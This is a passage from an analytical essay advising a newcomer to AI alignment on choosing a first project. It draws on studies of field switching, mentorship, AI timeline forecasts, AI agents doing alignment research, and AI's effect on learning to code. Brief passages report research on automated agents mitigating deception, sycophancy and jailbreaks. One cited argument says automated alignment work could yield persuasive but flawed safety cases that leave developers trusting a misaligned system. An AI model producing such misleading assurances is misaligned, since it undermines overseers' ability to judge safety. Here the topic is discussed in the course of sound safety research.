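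Moves between fields are nevertheless common at the start of a research career. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined all 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the doctorate. Many of these moves were between related subjects, such as from electrical engineering to theoretical computer science.

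### What it costs to change subject

Researchers in general tend to produce less influential work when they change subject. In *Nature* in 2025, Hill and colleagues compared millions of papers and patents with their authors' earlier ones and found that the further new work departed from the old, the less impact it had. They called this the "pivot penalty". Xiang and colleagues add that larger moves were also associated with less success in getting published, probably because researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts remain in the old field.

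An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study, in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the pattern. If work in a new area takes longer to win recognition, a count of early citations will make the move look worse than it was. The reviewer praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of changing direction enough, and questioned measuring how far someone had moved by journal instead of by field.

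The doctoral applicants are a better comparison for the newcomer than established scientists, who have much more to leave behind. Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between an applicant's old and new subjects by how much the language of research papers differed between the two. They compared applicants to the same programme in the same year, controlling for grades, test scores and several other characteristics. A move of average distance was associated with a 0.8 percentage point lower chance of admission, against an overall rate of 15%. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades, on a four-point scale, was associated with about the same reduction.

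The difference was larger after admission. At any given time, students who had made an average move graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than those who had stayed in their subject, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. If 20 of every 100 students who stayed finished in a given year, about 18 of every 100 similar movers would. Movers published about as many papers as those who stayed, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to produce exceptional work.

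These disadvantages are small enough to support the view that people can change subject early. The estimates may be too low, though, because universities admitted the movers despite their unusual background, perhaps for strengths that grades and test scores do not capture. The data also leave out people who considered a move and never applied.

A reference from someone in the new field may reduce the admissions penalty. The estimated penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants who had one. This difference was not statistically significant on the researchers' main measure of distance, but it was significant on both alternative measures. It also fits what alignment employers told MATS, which is that they trust endorsements from colleagues they know. If the newcomer chooses Project B, she could spend a few hours a week helping an alignment researcher, who could then vouch for her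 when she applies.

### Exploring and switching

Some findings seem to favour trying several subjects before settling on one. Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, studied 20,040 scientists, along with artists and film directors. A hot streak is a run of work with unusually high impact, which for scientists meant citations within ten years. Liu and colleagues measured how widely a person's work was spread with the formula

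*H* = −(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*) / log *n*,

where *n* is the number of papers in a period and *pᵢ* is the share of them on topic *i*. *H* is 0 if every paper is on the same topic and 1 if each is on a different one. For the chemist John Fenn, it was 0.55 before his hot streak and 0.25 during it, when he concentrated on the technique that won him a Nobel Prize.

A hot streak was 19.2% more likely than usual to begin when a scientist moved from a varied period to a focused one. If the usual chance were 10%, the chance during such a move would be about 12%. Variety without later focus and focus without earlier variety were both associated with a lower chance than usual. Liu and colleagues call the overall effect modest and the evidence correlational. They included only people with long careers, so their data leave out anyone who explored for several years and then left research.

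Research on topic switching seems to point the other way. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) analysed 3,420 physicists, each with at least 50 papers in American Physical Society journals, and measured how often they changed topic from one paper to the next. In roughly the first 12 years of their careers, the most productive tenth switched less than average. The tenth with the most citations per paper switched less than average throughout their careers.

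The two results are compatible because the measures differ. Suppose one researcher writes three papers on topic A, then three on B and three on C, while another rotates through A, B and C three times. Both have an *H* of 0.5, but the first changes topic at two of eight opportunities (25%) and the second at all eight. A beginner could explore several subjects and still finish a substantial piece of work on each before moving on.

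Zeng and colleagues suggest that some young scientists may also switch often because their area is dull or too difficult to make progress in. If so, telling them to stay would not make them productive. This is one reason the finding does not count against Nanda's advice to pivot after one- or two-week sprints. Another is that the study counts published papers, and most of his sprints would end before there was anything to publish.

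Neither study supports Project B over Project A. The newcomer can get variety within alignment by following the deception probe with a different project, such as one on how models come to refuse requests. If she joins the benchmark team for variety, Liu and colleagues' results are a reason for her to think about what she will eventually focus on.

### Leaving a mentor's topic

Many newcomers take their first topic from a mentor, so it also matters whether they should stay near it. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics between 1960 and 2017. They matched mentors who would later win a major prize with others who had similar records, such as their citations and number of students. The future prizewinners' protégés were about twice as likely as the other mentors'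 protégés to win prizes themselves, even if they had graduated before the mentor's award. Ma and colleagues therefore think these protégés had learned something about doing excellent research that does not appear in a publication record.

The protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. The odds of winning a prize were about 4.5 times lower for protégés who wrote all their papers with their mentors than for those who wrote none with them (a difference of 1.5 in log odds). This would support the view that a good mentor matters more than the first topic, but a successful career could also be the cause of the low share of joint papers. Someone who leaves research soon after a doctorate may have written most of her papers with her mentor, while someone who succeeds goes on to write many more without him.

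A later study, *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (Xing, Sun and colleagues, 2024), analysed more than 500,000 mentor–mentee pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. Mentees whose topics were moderately far from their mentors' had more long-term impact than those who stayed very close or moved very far away. The most successful often began in one of the mentor's secondary areas, where the mentor had published relatively little, and then developed topics of their own. They also benefited from working with the mentor's other collaborators.

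Project A could follow that pattern if the mentor had written one paper on deception probes but mainly studied something else. The newcomer would have an experienced critic without having to compete on the mentor's main subject. Project B would also give her a strong research environment, but neither her mentor nor the mentor's collaborators could help her much with the move if she wanted to continue in alignment afterwards.

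### From general machine learning to alignment

All these studies measure success by citations, prizes, admission or graduation, and none measures whether anyone used the research. Judged by citations, an incremental paper on sparse autoencoders would have looked like a good choice while the fad lasted, because others working on the topic would have cited it. A safety result that changed one company's testing might get hardly any citations.

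The fields in these studies also move more slowly than alignment. In Ma and colleagues' data, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than their peers for about ten years after graduating, then overtook them. Zeng and colleagues' "early career" lasts 12 years. If a fad in interpretability lasts a year or so, as Nanda estimates, the field could go through about ten in that time.

Measures of distance also don't capture the move the newcomer would have to make. Xiang and colleagues assign each degree to a broad subject category, and a doctorate on training efficiency and one on detecting deception would probably both count as artificial intelligence, so by that measure she would not have changed subject. That is encouraging about the technical skills she would need, but the harder part for her may be deciding to leave a successful team.

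No one seems to have published what share of the people who train in general machine learning, intending to move to alignment, later do so. That share affects how much Project B's training is worth to alignment. 80,000 Hours' informal comparison concerned people who had come back from corporate jobs, so it doesn't show what share come back. The advisers and researchers who warn that people never return are describing cases they have seen.

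The fellowship programmes' intake of people from other fields shows that such moves are possible, but it includes only the people who made them. If 30 people come to alignment each year after training in general machine learning, they could be 30 of 50 who once planned to, or 30 of 1,000.

Career advisers could find out how many people move to alignment after training by asking people about their plans before they start and contacting them again three years later, including those who have stopped replying to newsletters. If 40 of 100 people had moved, the true rate would probably be between about 30% and 50%, which is precise enough to tell whether moving is common or rare. They could also compare people who had set an end date for their training with those who hadn't, although the first group might have been more committed to alignment from the start.

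## How remaining time and AI research tools change the value of learning

Even a newcomer who is certain to return to alignment after Project B needs enough time to use what she learned. The simple formula *L* = *gT* gave a skill the same value every month until she stopped working. This overstates the total if the skill becomes less valuable over time or if AI systems take over the work, which some forecasters expect within a year or two.

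### How long Project B takes to pay off

The choice between Projects A and B resembles an investment. Project B costs her the useful result that Project A might have produced, and in return she may be a better engineer in every later year. To compare the two, measure everything in units of a trained researcher's yearly output, and define:

- *q*: the chance that she uses the new skill on alignment
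- *gA* and *gB*: how much Projects A and B would each add to her yearly output
- *δ*: the yearly rate at which the skill loses value
- *H*: the number of years she has left to use it (not the measure of variety in the hot-streak study)
- *D*: the direct impact she gives up by not doing Project A

Project B's advantage is then

*q*(*gB* − *gA*)(1 − e^(−*δH*))/*δ* − *D*.

The fraction converts her remaining years into years at full value. If the skill never loses value, the fraction equals *H*. At *δ* = 0.2, the skill keeps about 82% of its value after one year and 37% after five, so ten years of use are worth about 4.3 years at full value.

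Suppose Project A would add 0.06 to her yearly output and Project B 0.10, and Project A's result is worth 0.1, or about five weeks of a trained researcher's work. If *q* is 0.8, Project B gains 0.032 (0.8 × 0.04) on Project A each year. It makes up the 0.1 after about 3.1 years with no loss of value, or about 4.9 years if *δ* is 0.2. If *q* is 0.4 and *δ* is still 0.2, the extra learning is never worth more than 0.08 in total, so Project B never catches up.

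So far *q* has been the same for both projects, but three months on a successful benchmark team could make her less likely to work on alignment at all. If she has a 90% chance of using what Project A teaches and a 50% chance of using what Project B teaches, the expected gain is 0.054 a year for Project A and 0.050 for Project B. Project A is then the better choice even if its result is worthless, and more remaining time widens the gap.

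All these figures are invented, because nobody seems to have measured *q*, *gA*, *gB*, *δ* or *D* for first alignment projects. The gains are hard to measure in any profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that large datasets on AI use at work show people applying skills they already have, but reveal little about whether they are learning new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only on a small scale. Published forecasts exist only for *H*, and they differ by more than 20 years.

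### Forecasts of the time left

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the fast end of forecasts. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. By August the group judged that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

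METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in the group's next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland and colleagues published the update quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

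The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a forecast at the slow end, with its panel of experts giving a median date of 2050 for AGI, on the condition that AGI arrives this century. But Lee's *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026) compares the two groups' definitions and shows that they are forecasting different events. The panel's AGI has to outperform the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. AI could take over research inside AI companies long before it met that standard in law or accounting, so both forecasts could be right. The research milestone matters more to the newcomer because it concerns the job she is training for.

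Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, is closer to the fast end. In December 2025 he said AGI might be five to ten years away, but he now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

The table shows what these dates would mean for Project B, assuming she finishes at the start of 2027, *q* is 0.8, and her skill becomes useless on the forecast date.

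| Forecast | Years of use | B's advantage if the skill keeps its value | B's advantage at *δ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | 1 | −0.068 | −0.071 |
| AGI by the end of 2028 (Hassabis) | 2 | −0.036 | −0.047 |
| Automated coder by mid-2030 (Lifland's April median) | 3.5 | +0.012 | −0.019 |
| AGI by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 23 | +0.636 | +0.058 |

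The last assumption is crude, because a company that prefers automated researchers may still want people to check their work, and a skill may become useless well before a milestone is reached.

She can also weigh several possible dates. Suppose she expects to have either one year left or 23. If the skill keeps its value, a 10% chance of 23 years is enough to justify Project B, because the possible gain is so large. If the skill loses value at *δ* = 0.2, that chance would have to be about 55%. Even for someone who finds the slow forecasts plausible, the choice therefore depends on how long the skill will last.

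Recent forecasting records are a reason to trust the earlier dates more than the late ones. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. However, forecasters who were wrong about those 18 months may still be right about 2050.

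Naam, however, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, and that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter pieces of real research than the popular trends imply. He finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, extrapolations from benchmarks will underestimate *H*.

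A short horizon also reduces the value of Project A, because someone has to read her result, believe it and change a decision, which could take longer than a year. If only a third of the 0.1 could take effect within a year, the two projects would be about equal at *H* = 1. Project A remains more valuable over a short horizon only if someone is ready to use the result, for example a mentor whose team needs it.

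### Advice from people who expect little time

People who expect advanced AI soon still tell newcomers to learn, but to do it quickly or through useful work. In March 2025 Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he now thinks he underestimated the pace of progress. 80,000 Hours publishes a primer on why AGI could arrive soon, yet still covers career capital in its career guide. In the formula's terms, Todd's preference for founding a non-profit over a job in investing amounts to looking for a project with both a high *g* and a high *D*.

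Others disagree about how much preparation a short horizon allows. The newcomer who took up "info maxing" made preparation their main strategy, while the commenter who replied to Guy Raveh thought even two years of it had a significant downside.

These views conflict less over a first project than over a doctorate. Nanda's basics and mini-projects take six to eight weeks, which is at most about 8% of a two-year horizon. A four-year doctorate would end two years after that horizon, so it would help only if the student did useful research along the way. Over a short horizon, skills learned in the first month also matter more than those learned in the third, because the student can use them for longer. This favours starting with a small replication, whatever she does next.

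She also has to decide which skills to learn. Recent experiments with AI agents help explain why the employers that MATS interviewed expect to care more about research taste.

### What AI agents can already do in alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and jailbreaks. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small open model, and ran the training for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents could read one another's results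 before trying again.

For every problem, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety and gave them up to eight hours to devise a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

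Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised its score. The agents also worked only on problems that already had a good measure. Chen and colleagues contrast these with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of Project C. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

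Agents did much worse without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions, one of them about the personas language models adopt. For each question, an agent, again running Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model credit, and computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

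The agents did almost all of the engineering themselves. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, though Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one software bug. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to hit errors they could not get past.

The two agents showed poor judgement. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after tests too small to justify the decision. When an automated reviewer rejected draft after draft, they added caveats to their claims and kept the same approach. They also left more than half of their credit unspent.

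Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own methods. Still, a run of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions reproduced nearly all the failures.

### Which skills lose value first

The agents' strengths and weaknesses roughly follow Nanda's ordering of research skills. They could write and debug experiments, which he puts among the skills with the fastest feedback, but were bad at deciding when to change direction, which he puts among the slower ones. Quick, clear feedback may explain this pattern, since it helps beginners improve and also gives AI developers something to train on. If so, the skills a newcomer learns first will tend to have the highest *δ*.

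This weakens the case for Project B, which aims for a better score on a fixed benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues list a recent project in which agents reportedly beat the human baseline at speeding up the training of a small language model. At *δ* = 0.5, the extra learning from Project B would be worth at most 0.064, even with *q* at 0.8, so it could not make up for a *D* of 0.1. She would have a better case for choosing it if the team mainly taught her to notice hidden damage to the model from a faster method, because someone will have to check the agents' improvements.

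Part of Project A is also easy to automate. An agent could probably rebuild the deception probe and run it on a second model. It is less clear that an agent would choose a good test of misleading omissions, because that requires deciding what counts as misleading and whether the examples reveal the answer.

Research taste may not remain a human advantage for long either. The August update from the AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste. Opus 5 is newer than the model Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested. But P-Zero used tasks with checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that Opus 5 could have chosen a better direction in the two case studies.

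Some alignment work has no checkable answer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Agents might produce a convincing case that a new system is safe, with mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned system. If this is right, the ability to find a serious flaw in a polished argument will remain valuable after most coding has lost its value. People can practice this by playing TsviBT's game of breaking proposals or by following Nanda's advice to spend time trying to disprove every promising result.

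### What a newcomer learns when AI does the work

An AI agent could now do most of Project A for her. She might have a paper in a few weeks and still be unable to tell a failed method from a bug. Employers may already trust such a paper less, but the greater loss would be the learning she missed, since that was her main reason for doing the project.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how much people learn when AI helps them code. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Half, chosen at random, got an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026).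 A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant did not save a statistically significant amount of time.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| How they used it | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
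| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |
| Began with a few questions, then let it write everything | 4 | 35% |
| Let it write everything from the start | 4 | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the best scorers may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The lowest score is still a useful warning for newcomers, because someone who keeps asking an assistant to fix her code may feel that she is practising debugging when the assistant is doing it for her.

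Shen and Tamkin's assistant only answered questions in a chat window. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that edits the code directly. In the study, 54 computer science students were asked to build a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used the agent, and the others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, its users did only slightly better, and only because they had started with more complete code. Among the chatbot's users, students who knew more about web programming wrote more accurate code, but this was not true among the agent's users. A beginner who works mainly with an agent may therefore find it hard to tell from her results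 that she lacks a skill.

Both experiments lasted an hour or two, so neither shows what happens over a three-month project. Working programmers do report similar problems. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64% of respondents named loss of skill as a challenge of AI-assisted work, and the same share named weaker understanding of the generated code. But 19 of the 20 people interviewed said they build their own understanding before delegating an unfamiliar task, and 15 of them do so by asking the AI for explanations.

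Delegating may still be the better choice. Suppose Project A adds 0.06 to the newcomer's yearly output if she does the work herself, but only 0.02 if an agent does most of it. With 3.5 years left, a 90% chance that she uses the skill, and no loss in the skill's value over time, the value of what she learns falls from 0.189 to 0.063. But if delegation also cuts the project to a third of the time, she can finish three such projects, learn as much in total, and produce three results instead of one. This is better than doing one project herself if more than one of the three results is sound and useful. With only a year left, the extra results matter more relative to learning, because she has less time to use the skill.

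A beginner can't reliably tell which results are sound. Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced complete papers whose conclusions did not follow from their evidence, and it took experts to recognize this with confidence. A wrong result could also do harm, for instance by persuading a developer to rely on a deception probe that doesn't work.

She can get some of both benefits by dividing Project A differently. In weeks 1 to 4 she writes the replication herself, using AI for explanations but not for code or debugging. After that, she can let an agent run the experiments while she decides what to test, writing down the result she expects and what she would do if it came out differently. If the agent shortens a cycle from two weeks to two days, she would make about 31 such decisions in 500 hours instead of six. AI help could therefore give her more practice at the slower skills, if she can check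 the agent's work. Her mentor could test this at the end of week 4 by planting a bug in the probe's code and asking her to find it without AI.
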